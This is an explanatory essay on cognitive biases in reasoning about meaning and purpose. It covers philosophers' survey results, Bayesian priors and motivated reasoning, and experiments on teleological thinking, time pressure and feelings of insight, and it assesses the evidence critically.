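# Cognitive biases in reasoning about meaning and purpose, and why experts are not immune

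## Questions about meaning and purpose, and what counts as a bias

People ask whether the universe exists for a purpose, whether human life does, and what makes a life meaningful. No observation settles these questions, and experts who have spent their careers on them still disagree. A cognitive bias is a systematic influence on judgement from something irrelevant to the truth. For example, someone may conclude that the universe has a purpose because the alternative is frightening, or that it has none because their friends would find belief in one embarrassing, though neither reason is evidence for the conclusion.

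Psychologists have proposed several such influences, including a tendency to explain natural things in terms of purpose, trust in feelings of insight, and the fear of death. Philosophers have argued over whether their training protects them from these influences. The evidence is uneven, and later researchers have failed to reproduce several of the best-known results. Even a reliable result is easy to misread, because the word "meaning" covers at least three different questions.

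### Cosmic purpose, meaning in life and felt meaning

A cosmic purpose is a purpose for which the universe, or life as a whole, exists. It would probably require God or something else transcendent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* observes, because someone would have to intend it. Whether there is one is a question about what exists and how it came about.

Questions about meaning in life are about a kind of value that an individual life can have. Most contemporary analytic philosophers who write about life's meaning work on these questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026). They largely agree that such meaning comes in degrees and differs from both happiness and moral rightness. For example, a scientific discovery can add meaning to a life without making it happier or more virtuous. They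 disagree about the source of meaning. Supernaturalists hold that God or a soul is necessary for meaning, or for the greatest kind of it, while naturalists think a purely physical world is enough. Among naturalists, subjectivists tie meaning to each person's own aims and attachments, and objectivists believe that at least some standards hold regardless of what anyone wants.

Felt meaning is a person's own sense that life is meaningful. Kauppinen points out in *The Experience of Meaning* (2021) that this is what psychologists measure, even when they say they study "meaning in life". Most psychologists now divide it into three parts, which Martela and Steger defined in *The three meanings of meaning in life* (2016): coherence, the sense that one's life is comprehensible; purpose, the sense of having core goals and a direction; and significance, the sense that one's life has inherent value and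 is worth living.

The parts are easier to define than to measure separately. Martela and Steger (2022), in *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, gave 52 questionnaire items to 301 Americans and found that the answers fell into three groups, as the theory predicted. But people who score high on one part usually score high on the others. Anoschin, Zimmermann and Remmers (2025), in *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure*, note that the correlations between the three scores often exceed 0.70, where 1 would mean that each score perfectly predicted the others.

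An answer to one of the three questions may not settle the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Camus as someone who thought that only God could give life meaning and that there is no God. It is equally consistent to believe in God and think God irrelevant to what makes a life meaningful. St Quinton and Trafimow (2025) remark in *Meaning in life research* that a person may feel sure of knowing the meaning of life and yet find none in their own. The reverse happens too. Whether felt meaning can differ from meaning in life is more contentious. If objectivists are right, someone who finds deep fulfilment in memorising a department store's inventory is probably mistaken about what gives life meaning. Some subjectivists would say there is nothing to be right or wrong about beyond the fulfilment itself.

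### "It happened for a reason"

Suppose a healthy young man dies of a stroke, and his sister says that it happened for a reason. She may mean that God or fate intended the death, which is a claim about cosmic purpose. She may mean that something worthwhile came of it, perhaps because she now raises money for stroke research and this work gives her life meaning. Or she may be saying that the death has begun to fit into a story she can live with. Kauppinen describes how bereavement disorients people because the person for whose sake they did things is gone, and it no longer makes sense to go on as before. A story that restores their sense of order raises felt meaning, specifically coherence.

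She makes a mistake if she takes her relief as a sign that someone intended the death, because the story might bring the same relief even if it were false. A pessimistic friend can make the opposite mistake, reasoning that since nobody intended the death, nothing she does in response to it can matter. That follows only if a life needs a cosmic purpose to be meaningful, which most naturalists deny.

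People who say that events happen for a reason often do mean the cosmic claim. In *World assumptions and their role when facing trauma in urban Sierra Leone*, ten of the 16 students interviewed attributed events to a destiny given by God. Three others said that things happen because of how people behave, so even in this small group "reason" could mean either an intention behind an event or simply its cause.

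Researchers can mix different questions about meaning in their own surveys. Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021) reports how nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies answered what it describes as a question about "the meaning of life". The most common answer was family, and work, material well-being and health were also prominent. These are sensible answers about what makes a life meaningful, but they don't show what respondents think the universe is for.

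Questionnaires on felt meaning have the opposite problem. Some measure significance by asking whether one's life matters given the size of the universe, or whether it will still matter in a thousand years. Martela and Steger object that a person might answer no and still find life well worth living. *Dare to know! The existential costs of a faith in science* (Folk, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire of this type with 501 American adults. Religious faith correlated at 0.42 with significance, which the cosmic questions measure, but at only 0.09 with purpose and 0.07 with coherence. "Scientific reductionism", which includes being comfortable with the idea that the world is just atoms and molecules, correlated at −0.40 with significance and at about zero with the other two. Part of the link between religion and felt meaning may therefore arise because the significance items are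 close to questions about religious belief. Probably not all of it does, since faith correlated at 0.24 with a general rating of meaning, and reductionism at −0.19. Whatever the cause, a correlation between a belief and felt meaning is not evidence about whether the belief is true.

### Why errors are hard to detect

Researchers can compare felt meaning with what people report and do, but they lack even this limited check for cosmic purpose and meaning in life.

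People don't agree on what observation would count as evidence of purpose. Many physicists think that certain physical constants lie in a narrow range that permits life, a claim known as fine-tuning. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*), 32% of the philosophers who answered a question about fine-tuning called the values a brute fact, 22% said there was no fine-tuning, 17% favoured design and 15% favoured a multiverse. People may disagree even about what to conclude from an event they can all see. *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers* reports how people in China expected the outcome of a prayer to affect belief in God or gods. All groups expected a successful prayer to strengthen belief. After a failed prayer, non-believers expected a large fall in belief, Christians and worshippers of local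 deities expected a smaller and less consistent fall, and Muslims expected a rise.

Part of the difficulty is logical. St Quinton and Trafimow explain, in the context of questionnaire research, that a theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. "God exists" does not predict that prayers succeed unless we also assume that God grants requests of that kind. "The universe has no purpose" also predicts very little without added assumptions.

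Questions about meaning and purpose also lack feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and over a few hundred forecasts can discover that "70%" has been too high. A philosopher can hold a mistaken view of cosmic purpose for forty years without any event correcting it. Bourget and Chalmers compared philosophers who answered their survey in both 2009 and 2020 and found that most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points. They say this supports the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, although net figures hide changes that cancel out. We would expect such stability whether philosophers had good reasons for their views or just never had their mistakes corrected.

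The standards of success are also disputed, most obviously for meaning in life. Objectivists often argue from cases, such as a man who succeeds in keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. They argue that achieving this goal does not make his life meaningful. Some subjectivists alter their theory to avoid implying that it does, and others accept the implication. Most readers decide by intuition, a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, and philosophers disagree about how far to trust intuitions. In the PhilPapers survey, 49% accepted or leaned towards intuition-based philosophy as one of the most useful or important methods, and 29% rejected it or leaned against it. Opinion has also shifted with changes in method. Subjectivism dominated in the middle of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lost its dominance once philosophers came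 to accept forms of argument that could be used to defend objective value.

### How philosophers divide on the meaning of life

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question read "Meaning of life: subjective, objective, or nonexistent?"

| Answer | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 33.0% | 28.3% |
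| Objective | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Nonexistent | 16.1% | 14.9% |
| Other | 23.6% | – |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. The percentages leave out the 60 people who skipped the question or felt too unfamiliar with it. That leaves 1,725 respondents, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, the survey's official results page. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented among respondents, and men were too, to a lesser extent.

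No answer comes near a majority, but the figures are a poor guide to what philosophers think about cosmic purpose because the question does not specify which sense of "meaning" it concerns. A theist thinking of God's plan and an atheist who believes that relieving suffering is worthwhile regardless of what anyone wants could both choose "objective". Someone who chooses "nonexistent" may deny a cosmic purpose but still think many individual lives are meaningful.

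The wording has misled at least one capable reader. The 2021 post *what contemporary philosophers believe*, on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, asks why the 32% who believe in an objective meaning of life "don't tell us" what it is. That would be a fair demand if they believed in one hidden purpose for everybody. But an objectivist in the philosophers' sense believes in standards that many different lives can meet, and can do so without believing in God. In the survey, 553 respondents endorsed an objective meaning and 335 endorsed theism, so at least 218 of the objectivists did not endorse theism.

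Bourget and Chalmers do not present the results as a guide to what is true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The split also does not show that anyone is biased, since people can disagree for several other reasons.

### Bias, random error, priors and values

Random error has no consistent cause. If a tired examiner marks the same essay on cosmic purpose twice and gives it 61 and then 66, the difference is random error. If the examiner gives higher marks whenever an essay reaches a comforting conclusion, however good the argument, the marks are biased. Averaging many of the examiner's marks reduces the random error but not the bias. Systematic errors can differ in direction from person to person. Hope may pull one examiner towards belief, and resentment of a religious upbringing may pull another away from it. Both are biased even if their marks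 average out correctly.

A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before considering new evidence. Bayes' rule states how evidence should change it. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Anna gives cosmic purpose a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and Ben gives it 5%, or 1 to 19. Both then learn of evidence that they agree has a likelihood ratio of 3, so each multiplies their odds by 3. Anna's odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, and Ben's become 3 to 19, about 14%. They still disagree widely, though both have handled the evidence correctly.

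Now suppose Anna wants there to be a purpose, and so counts the evidence as six times as probable if there is one. Her odds become 6 to 4, or 60%, and the extra 17 points come from her wish. If Ben dislikes the idea and so treats the evidence as worthless, he stays at 5% when he should have moved to 14%. Both are letting the conclusion they want steer their reasoning, which is called motivated reasoning. A wish could also have set the prior, which is harder to detect because there may be no agreed prior for comparison. Most philosophers allow some latitude here. In the PhilPapers survey, 70% accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% took the opposite view.

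Bayes' rule imposes one constraint whatever the prior. If an answered prayer would raise the probability that God exists, an unanswered one must lower it, if only slightly, because the prior is a weighted average of the probabilities after each outcome. The Muslim participants in the Chinese prayer study expected belief to rise in both cases. They may have been predicting that praying deepens faith, but if they were weighing evidence, their expectation was incoherent. A non-believer who counted failed prayers as evidence against God's existence and gave successful ones no weight would break the same rule.

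A difference in values is not in itself a sign of bias. Of the philosophers who answered a question about whether they would choose immortality, 45% said they would and 41% said they would not. Two of them could agree on every fact about what an endless life would be like and still want different things. A preference is suspect when something irrelevant changes it, such as the order of the options in a questionnaire.

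### Unsound, unjustified and false

Three separate faults are easy to confuse when a bias in someone's reasoning makes it tempting to conclude that the person is wrong. An argument is unsound if a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow. A belief is unjustified if the person who holds it lacks good enough grounds for it. A belief is false if it misrepresents the world.

Someone might argue that if the universe had a purpose, people would feel awe under the night sky, and since they do feel awe, it has a purpose. The conclusion does not follow, because people might feel awe for some other reason. A person who believes in a cosmic purpose on this ground alone holds an unjustified belief, but the universe may still have a purpose, and someone who rejects the argument may have better grounds for believing that it does. Someone else might argue that if the universe had no purpose, there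 would be pointless suffering, and since there is pointless suffering, it has no purpose. This argument has the same flaw, and its conclusion may also be true.

A justified belief can be false as well. A juror who convicts on strong but fabricated evidence has good grounds and the wrong man.

Biased reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. If Anna believes in a cosmic purpose only because she wants to, and Ben denies it only because he wants to, one of them is right. A debunking argument is meant to show, from a belief's origin, that the belief is unjustified, which leaves open whether it is true.

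## The tendency to explain nature and events by purpose

A teleological explanation explains a thing or event by the purpose it serves. "Pens have ink so that people can write" is a good one because people make pens for writing. "Birds have wings in order to fly" is acceptable even if nobody intended the wings, because flight helped winged ancestors survive and reproduce, which is part of why birds have wings today. The sentence would be wrong if it meant that wings appeared because birds were going to need them.

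Rain is not a product of natural selection. Plants benefit from it, but clouds that water plants do not leave more descendants than clouds that rain on the sea. Most accidents are similar, in that a power cut may lead to someone's promotion without having happened for that purpose. Psychologists call teleological explanations of such things unwarranted, on the assumption that nobody intends the rain. A person who thinks God sends it for the plants rejects that assumption, and the experiments do not test it. The experiments can show whether people's answers depend on something irrelevant to why rain falls, such as how many seconds they have to reply.

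### Children, and adults under time pressure

In the 1990s, psychologists disagreed about how widely young children explain things by their purpose. Keil thought that children, like adults, limit such explanations to artefacts and the parts of living things. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, proposed that young children explain things of all kinds this way, a tendency she called promiscuous teleology. In her earlier studies, preschoolers said that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions "for walking". They also tended to agree that a tiger is "made for something", although they could have answered instead that walking and being seen at a zoo are just things it can do.

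Kelemen showed 48 American children, aged about seven to ten, and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects such as a pointy rock. She asked them to choose between a physical explanation for why the rocks were pointy (stuff had built up over time) and a purpose. The purpose benefited either the rock (animals would not smash it) or others (animals could scratch themselves on it). Children were more likely than adults to choose purposes, for rocks as well as for animals. In a second study, she first described the physical process that forms such objects, and only the oldest children became less likely to choose purposes. This makes it less likely that the younger children had chosen purposes only because they had never heard of an alternative.

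Kelemen suggests that children learn early that people act for goals and use objects for purposes, and that they extend this understanding to nature until they learn how natural processes work. If so, learning might replace the tendency or only hide it. In 2009 Kelemen and Rosset looked for the tendency in undergraduates by giving them little time to think. Students who saw each sentence for a few seconds accepted more unwarranted teleological explanations than students without a time limit. The limit was not strict, however. As Roberts, Handley and Polito point out in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, the students ticked boxes on paper and could still answer after a sentence had left the screen.

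### The study of physical scientists

People whose work is to explain nature without purposes provide a harder test of this tendency. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, recruited scientists from top-ranked American universities. They were chemists, geologists and physicists, according to Newswise's *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*. According to Patheos' *Under pressure, even scientists say things exist for a purpose* (2012), the study compared 79 scientists with 49 Boston residents of similar age with bachelor's degrees and with 179 undergraduates.

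Everyone judged sentences true or false on a computer. Half of each group had as long as they liked, and the other half had 3.2 seconds per sentence, which is just enough for almost everybody to read one. The test sentences were of the type "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Control sentences, whose answers are not in dispute, came in four kinds:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
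| Causal | Conception occurs because sperm and eggs fuse together | Snowflakes are white because they are symmetrical |
| Teleological | Children wear mittens in the winter in order to keep their hands warm | Window blinds have slats so that they can capture dust |

The controls are there to detect people who answer carelessly or reject every sentence that mentions a purpose. A scientist who rejected all such sentences would wrongly mark the one about mittens as false.

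The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted explanations than either comparison group, but like everyone else they accepted more under the time limit. They remained accurate on the control sentences. Roberts and colleagues report a difference between the hurried and unhurried conditions of 14 percentage points for test sentences and 3 for controls.

In a second study, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston compared the scientists with humanities scholars (73, according to Patheos). The scientists knew far more science, but their teleological tendencies were no weaker. Humanities scholars also accepted more unwarranted explanations when hurried, as The Psychologist reported. So scientific training does not seem to explain why the scientists did better than the public. A long education might, but people who become professors may have been less inclined to accept such explanations to begin with. We also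 cannot infer from the humanities scholars' results how philosophers would do, since philosophers are trained differently.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston conclude that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education teaches them to override this tendency without removing it. They reason that overriding a first answer takes time, so a time limit should expose that answer. If hurried people accept more purpose-based explanations but judge other sentences about as well, purpose was probably their first answer. If this happens even to physicists, their training has not replaced that first answer.

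Other findings fit this account. Roberts and colleagues cite research in which people with Alzheimer's disease accepted more unwarranted purposes than healthy people of the same age, and adults with little schooling accepted more than adults with a lot. The effect of time pressure also appears outside Western countries. In *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017) tested adults in China, where religious and philosophical traditions are very different from those in the West. Hurrying them changed their responses by 14 points on test sentences and 6 on control sentences.

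### Does time pressure reveal a default?

Hurried people may read less carefully or say "true" more readily. The controls in the 2013 study were meant to rule this out, but Roberts and colleagues noticed a weakness in how researchers had used them. The 3-point difference was an average over true and false controls. Someone who says "true" too readily will still get the true controls right, so the average can hide a larger drop in accuracy on the false ones. The fair comparison is between unwarranted purpose explanations and plainly false sentences, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark".

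Roberts and colleagues made this comparison in two preregistered studies, using the same 3.2-second limit. They recruited 273 people online for the first and 250 Australian psychology students for the second. The percentages below are for participants who met the accuracy and speed requirements.

| Sentences accepted as true | No limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purposes, study 1 | 38% | 55% |
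| Plainly false controls, study 1 | 5% | 14% |
| Unwarranted purposes, study 2 | 39% | 60% |
| Plainly false controls, study 2 | 5% | 15% |

Time pressure increased acceptance of unwarranted purposes by more percentage points than acceptance of plainly false sentences. But people varied much more in how many unwarranted purposes they accepted, and once Roberts and colleagues took this spread into account, the effect on the false sentences was larger. Calculated from the averages, time pressure roughly doubled the odds that people would accept an unwarranted purpose and roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a plain falsehood. We would not conclude that people have a hidden belief that doorbells exist to make dogs bark, so the effect of time pressure alone is poor evidence of a hidden belief about trees.

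The default account also implies that people take longer to reject an unwarranted purpose than to accept one, because rejecting it means overriding their first answer. But without a time limit, participants in the first study took an average of 4.5 seconds to reject such sentences and 4.4 seconds to accept them. The data from that study were about six times as probable if response times did not differ as if they did, and the data from the second study were about thirteen times as probable.

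Another flaw in the method probably had the opposite effect. In the first study, 62 people in the hurried group failed the requirements, compared with 11 in the other group. Those who failed tended to do worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and people who do worse on such puzzles accept more unwarranted purposes, so removing them probably lowered the hurried group's acceptance rate.

In the table, the answers people gave with unlimited time are better evidence of a teleological tendency than the effect of time pressure. These people accepted nearly two fifths of the unwarranted explanations by purpose but only a twentieth of the plain falsehoods, and careless reading cannot easily explain a gap that large. It remains doubtful whether people think of a purpose first and education then suppresses it. Roberts and colleagues suggest that educated adults may have both a purpose and a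 mechanism in mind, with neither reliably coming first.

### The relational reading

People may also accept these sentences without meaning what Kelemen takes them to mean. In *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that someone who says rain is for plants may only mean that plants need it. They call this reading relational because it concerns how two things are connected, and deictic because it depends on a point of view. Pine trees are for nesting in from a jay's point of view and may be for something else from a beetle's, but nobody has to have designed them for either use.

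They think this resolves two puzzles. Infants can distinguish living things from artefacts, so it would be strange if schoolchildren confused them. Indigenous people without Western schooling often know more about ecology than most Western-educated adults do, so it would be odd if they accepted purposes out of ignorance of nature. Some of the sentences are also closer to the truth than they look. Jays eat insects that harm pines and disperse pine seeds, and pines grow poorly where the birds have left. So pines grow where they do partly because they provide homes for birds.

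As evidence for the relational reading, ojalehto and colleagues cite preschoolers' answers when asked why birds go up in trees. The children often took the bird's perspective, saying for example that birds love living there. But birds do go up trees to eat and nest, so the answers are reasonable on either theory. Kelemen's tiger question is more informative because children could have said that walking was just something a tiger can do, but they tended to choose "made for something" instead. This counts against the relational reading, at least for preschoolers, unless they missed the difference between the two options.

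The reading is more plausible for adults judging sentences in 3.2 seconds. Trees produce oxygen and animals need it, so a hurried chemist could notice that dependence, miss the words "so that", and press "true" without thinking of design. Mentioning a real effect would not be enough, since doorbells make dogs bark without dogs needing them, and people with time rejected nearly all the false controls.

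The two theories lead to different predictions about follow-up questions. If people who say that rain is for plants mean that plants need rain, they should be just as willing to say that rain is for frogs, and to say both without believing that anyone intended it. If they have design in mind, they should be more willing to agree that someone or something meant the rain to fall. A "true" or "false" response to one sentence cannot distinguish between the two theories.

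### Purpose in life events

Explaining why trees make oxygen differs from deciding that a brother's stroke happened for a reason. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023) studied the purposes that people find in events. Participants read pairs of unrelated events and rated to what extent one event had a purpose for the other. In one pair, a power cut during a thunderstorm forces you to do a big job by hand, and then you get a raise.

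They wanted to know whether people who find many such purposes reason badly about causes or form associations too easily. To distinguish these explanations, they used an effect called blocking, which Kamin first reported in rats in 1969. A rat first learns that a tone predicts an electric shock. The tone then sounds together with a light, and the shock follows as before. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicted the shock and so the shock was not surprising.

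In the simplest theories of this kind of learning, each experience changes the strength of an association as follows:

change in association = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose we score an allergic reaction as 1, and someone who has learned about food A expects 0.9 after eating it. They then eat A and B together and have a reaction. The error is 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the association between B and allergy grows by only 0.05. If their brain registered an error of 0.6 instead, the association would grow by 0.30, and they would come to suspect B without good reason.

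Participants in the experiments predicted allergic reactions to foods. In one version they could do well by learning associations alone. In the other they first learned the rule that two foods that each cause a reaction cause a stronger one together. They could then work out that food B was harmless, because foods A and B together had caused only an ordinary reaction. Weak blocking suggests faulty association in the first version and faulty reasoning in the second.

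Across three experiments with 600 people in total, those who saw more purpose in random events tended to show weaker blocking in the associative version. When Ongchoco and colleagues combined the second and third experiments, in which everyone did both versions, the regression coefficient was 0.28 (p = 0.003) for the associative version and 0.13 (p = 0.16) for the reasoning version. In their computational model, the link comes from excessive prediction errors, which make random events seem more significant to some people than they are, before those people reason about them.

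The evidence is only suggestive. In the first experiment, the associative version did not produce reliable blocking in the group as a whole. The p-values for the key result in the three experiments were 0.041, 0.039 and 0.035, and if the effect were large, at least one would probably be much smaller. But all three effects were in the same direction, and the third experiment was a preregistered replication. The evidence that reasoning plays no part is even weaker. In the second experiment, the coefficient for the reasoning version was 0.21, close to the 0.28 for the associative version.

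People who saw more purpose in random events also tended to report more distress from delusion-like beliefs. The correlation was 0.52 in the first experiment but 0.20 in the other two combined. The participants came from the general population, so these correlations are not evidence that people who think events happen for a reason are deluded.

If the account is right, the sister of the man who died of a stroke did not necessarily reason badly. His death and the charity work that followed may feel connected because both were so unexpected. But the allergy task measures how people learn to predict one event from another. To see a purpose in these events, she must also suppose that one happened for the sake of the other, and the model does not explain that step.

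### Teleology and moral judgement

If people assume that outcomes have purposes, they might also assume that someone who causes harm meant to. Davenport and Coley (2025) tested in *Means to an end* whether this assumption explains why people sometimes condemn accidents. In one of their stories, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, and the friend dies of poisoning. In another version, she believes the powder is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. A person who condemns the first woman or excuses the second is judging by the outcome instead of the intention.

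Davenport and Coley tried to make people think more in terms of purpose to see whether their moral judgements changed. In their first study, some students prepared for the task by reading a text about when explanations by purpose are appropriate and answering questions such as why candles have wicks. Contrary to the intended effect, these students accepted fewer unwarranted purposes, an average of 4.7 out of nine, compared with 5.6 among students who had read something unrelated. Davenport and Coley think the text warned readers about the mistake. As in earlier studies, students accepted more unwarranted purposes under time pressure, averaging 5.9 when they had to answer within two seconds and 4.5 when they had to wait ten seconds.

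The students who read the text also made fewer judgements based on outcomes, though only when they had time to think. They did not become better at recognising what the characters intended, however, so this result does not support the theory. Someone who knows that the accidental poisoner meant no harm might still condemn her for seeming careless, for example.

The second study used a subtler prime. Half of the 134 participants judged the sentences about purposes before the moral stories, and half after. The order did not affect their moral judgements. People who accepted more of the sentences about purposes tended to judge accidental harm as less permissible, with a correlation of −0.25, but the other three correlations that the theory predicted were not significant. Davenport and Coley conclude that teleology is unlikely to influence such judgements strongly.

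The accidental discovery that a short text reduced acceptance by nearly one sentence in nine may be more useful. It suggests that some people agree with these sentences because they have not considered their literal meaning. Readers of the text still accepted about half of the sentences.

### Agreeing with such sentences and believing in a cosmic purpose

These experiments asked about oxygen, rocks and power cuts, so they don't establish that people believe in a cosmic purpose because they are prone to find purposes everywhere. Without contradicting themselves, people can give a different answer about the universe than about rain. A theist may think that God created the universe for a reason but lets physical laws determine the weather, so that no particular shower has a purpose. An atheist may agree that rain is for plants, meaning that plants need it.

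Belief in unwarranted purposes is related to religious belief, but not closely. In the first study by Roberts and colleagues, acceptance of unwarranted purposes correlated at 0.21 with a measure of religious belief and experience. In their second, the correlation was 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero. An earlier set of three large online studies had found a relationship, and Roberts, Handley and Polito report in *The Design Stance, Intentional Stance, and Teleological Beliefs* that it was not just due to religious people accepting more false statements in general. Either belief could contribute to the other. A person who finds purposes everywhere may find it easier to believe in God, and belief in God gives people a reason to think that rain and oxygen serve a purpose.

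A correlation of 0.21 means that religiosity and acceptance of purposes share about 4% of their variation, so most of the variation in acceptance must come from something else. Many people who reject a cosmic purpose are presumably as inclined as everyone else to accept purpose-based sentences about trees and oxygen.

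## Feelings of insight and meaning treated as evidence

A conclusion about life's purpose can arrive suddenly and feel certain before the person has found any reason for it. Psychologists call this an "aha" experience, or insight. Danek and Wiley (2017) found in *What about False Insights?* that the experience consists mainly of pleasure, suddenness and certainty. Trusting it means treating a feeling as evidence. This is sometimes reasonable, because puzzle solutions that come with an aha are more likely to be right.

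### Why insight is a good guide on puzzles

Danek and Wiley showed 70 students films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. The students rated how strongly each solution felt like an aha, from 0 to 100, without learning whether it was right. Correct solutions averaged 66.5 and wrong ones 52.3, but 37% of the wrong solutions scored above 66.5. The students also gave more wrong solutions (1,124) than correct ones (654). If about 55% of the correct solutions scored above 66.5, a solution rated that highly had about a 46% chance of being right, compared with 37% for all solutions.

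The link between feeling insight and being right is closer on word puzzles. In *The Aha! Glow* (2026), McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues gave 100 people puzzles such as finding the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" (cheese). The odds that an answer was correct nearly doubled with each extra point of insight on a scale from 0 to 10. This is probably partly because participants were told to guess when stuck, and people know when they are guessing.

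The theory of the Eureka heuristic, a mental shortcut, explains why the feeling is informative. Much of puzzle-solving is unconscious, so solvers can't inspect the steps that led to an idea. According to the theory, an aha signals that the idea fits what they already know, and they can act on it without working out the reasons. The signal is only as reliable as that knowledge. On word puzzles the knowledge is usually sound, because people have used and heard these words all their lives. They can also check "cheese" against the three clues in a few seconds.

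McGuinness and colleagues asked the same 100 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick, a task with no single right answer. Two judges rated the ideas. The correlation within each person between insight and the judges' ratings averaged only 0.16, compared with 0.59 between insight and accuracy on the word puzzles. Each extra point of insight raised people's ratings of their own ideas by 0.27 points but the judges' ratings by only 0.08. McGuinness and colleagues call this inflation the "Aha! glow".

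McGuinness and colleagues found a similar pattern in diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had kept for two weeks. Each person rated the creativity of their best idea of the day from 1 to 7, and again six months later. For ideas that came with an aha moment, the writers' ratings fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of other ideas rose in both groups. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists can trust insight more because their problems tend to have one answer that they can check. But the writers' aha ideas had started with the highest ratings, and very high ratings tend to fall when people rate the same thing again, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

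### Why worldviews have no track record

We can't measure how often an aha moment about cosmic purpose is right, because there is no list of correct answers to check it against. The brick task at least had judges who largely agreed with each other.

The feeling's success on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable here. If an aha signals that an idea fits a person's existing beliefs, a lifelong believer may have one when thinking that a chance meeting was providence, and a lifelong atheist may have one when thinking that religion is only a comfort for people who fear death. Both may be right that the idea fits, but this supports the idea only as far as the older beliefs deserve trust, and nobody has been able to check those either.

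Disagreement is a limited test of whether insight is reliable. If a hundred people were suddenly certain that the universe has a purpose and another hundred were suddenly certain that it has none, half of them would be right. Across the whole group, insight would be no more reliable than a coin toss, though one side might still have better reasons.

Even someone whose insights have an excellent record in one field can be misled by them in another. The mathematician John Nash, who won a Nobel prize, came to believe that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. When asked why, he said his ideas about supernatural beings had come to him "the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Other mathematicians could check his proofs, but his only evidence for the aliens was the feeling of insight.

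### The anagram experiments

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tell Nash's story in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, a study of whether an aha about one thing can make another seem true. They wrote 15 claims about the world that nobody can prove or disprove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion" and "It is useless to pursue justice". People in the anagram group saw a claim with its last word missing and the scrambled letters of that word below it (e.g. "oinliusl"). They had 15 seconds to solve the anagram. The complete claim then appeared, and they rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), then reported whether they had had an aha while solving the anagram. A control group only read and rated the complete claims.

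Laukkonen and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,500 Americans and repeated it on another 1,500. They excluded people who had solved none or all of the anagrams, and people who had reported an aha moment on none or all of them. This left 443 people in the anagram group and 807 controls in the first sample, and 434 people in the anagram group and 805 controls in the second.

| Average truth rating (1–12) | First sample | Second sample |
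|---|---|---|
| Control group | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram group, all claims | 6.62 | 6.81 |
| Anagram group, claims without an aha | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram group, claims with an aha | 7.21 | 7.34 |

Only the comparison between the two groups is randomised. The anagram group gave higher ratings, by 0.46 standard deviations in the first sample and 0.29 in the second. Ease of reading is unlikely to explain the difference, since the controls had the easier task and gave lower ratings. But the controls had no anagrams to solve, so the exclusions removed people only from the anagram group, and removed more than a third of that group in the first sample. Those who remained may have been more attentive than the controls, or more inclined to agree with what they read.

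The comparison between claims with and without an aha, which found differences of 0.23 and 0.25 standard deviations, is correlational because researchers can't assign people to have an aha. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may find the word "illusion" more quickly, and then both have an aha and rate the claim as true. Laukkonen and colleagues note that the claims people found most believable produced about as many ahas as the least believable ones. A claim's general popularity is therefore unlikely to explain the link between ahas and truth ratings, but an individual's own beliefs still could.

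The table also suggests that insight explains only part of the difference between the groups. In both samples, the anagram group rated claims higher than the controls did even when reporting no aha moment, and at least half of the difference remained on those claims.

A second experiment dealt with the uneven exclusions by giving everyone anagrams with hints. People who solved each anagram as part of the claim gave an average truth rating of 6.94. Those who solved the anagram first and then waited ten seconds to see the claim averaged 5.98, close to two other groups who rated the claims before solving any anagram that could affect their ratings (5.97 and 5.90). With no delay, people rated claims higher when they had an aha moment (7.54 against 6.60). After the delay, having one made almost no difference (6.20 against 6.02).

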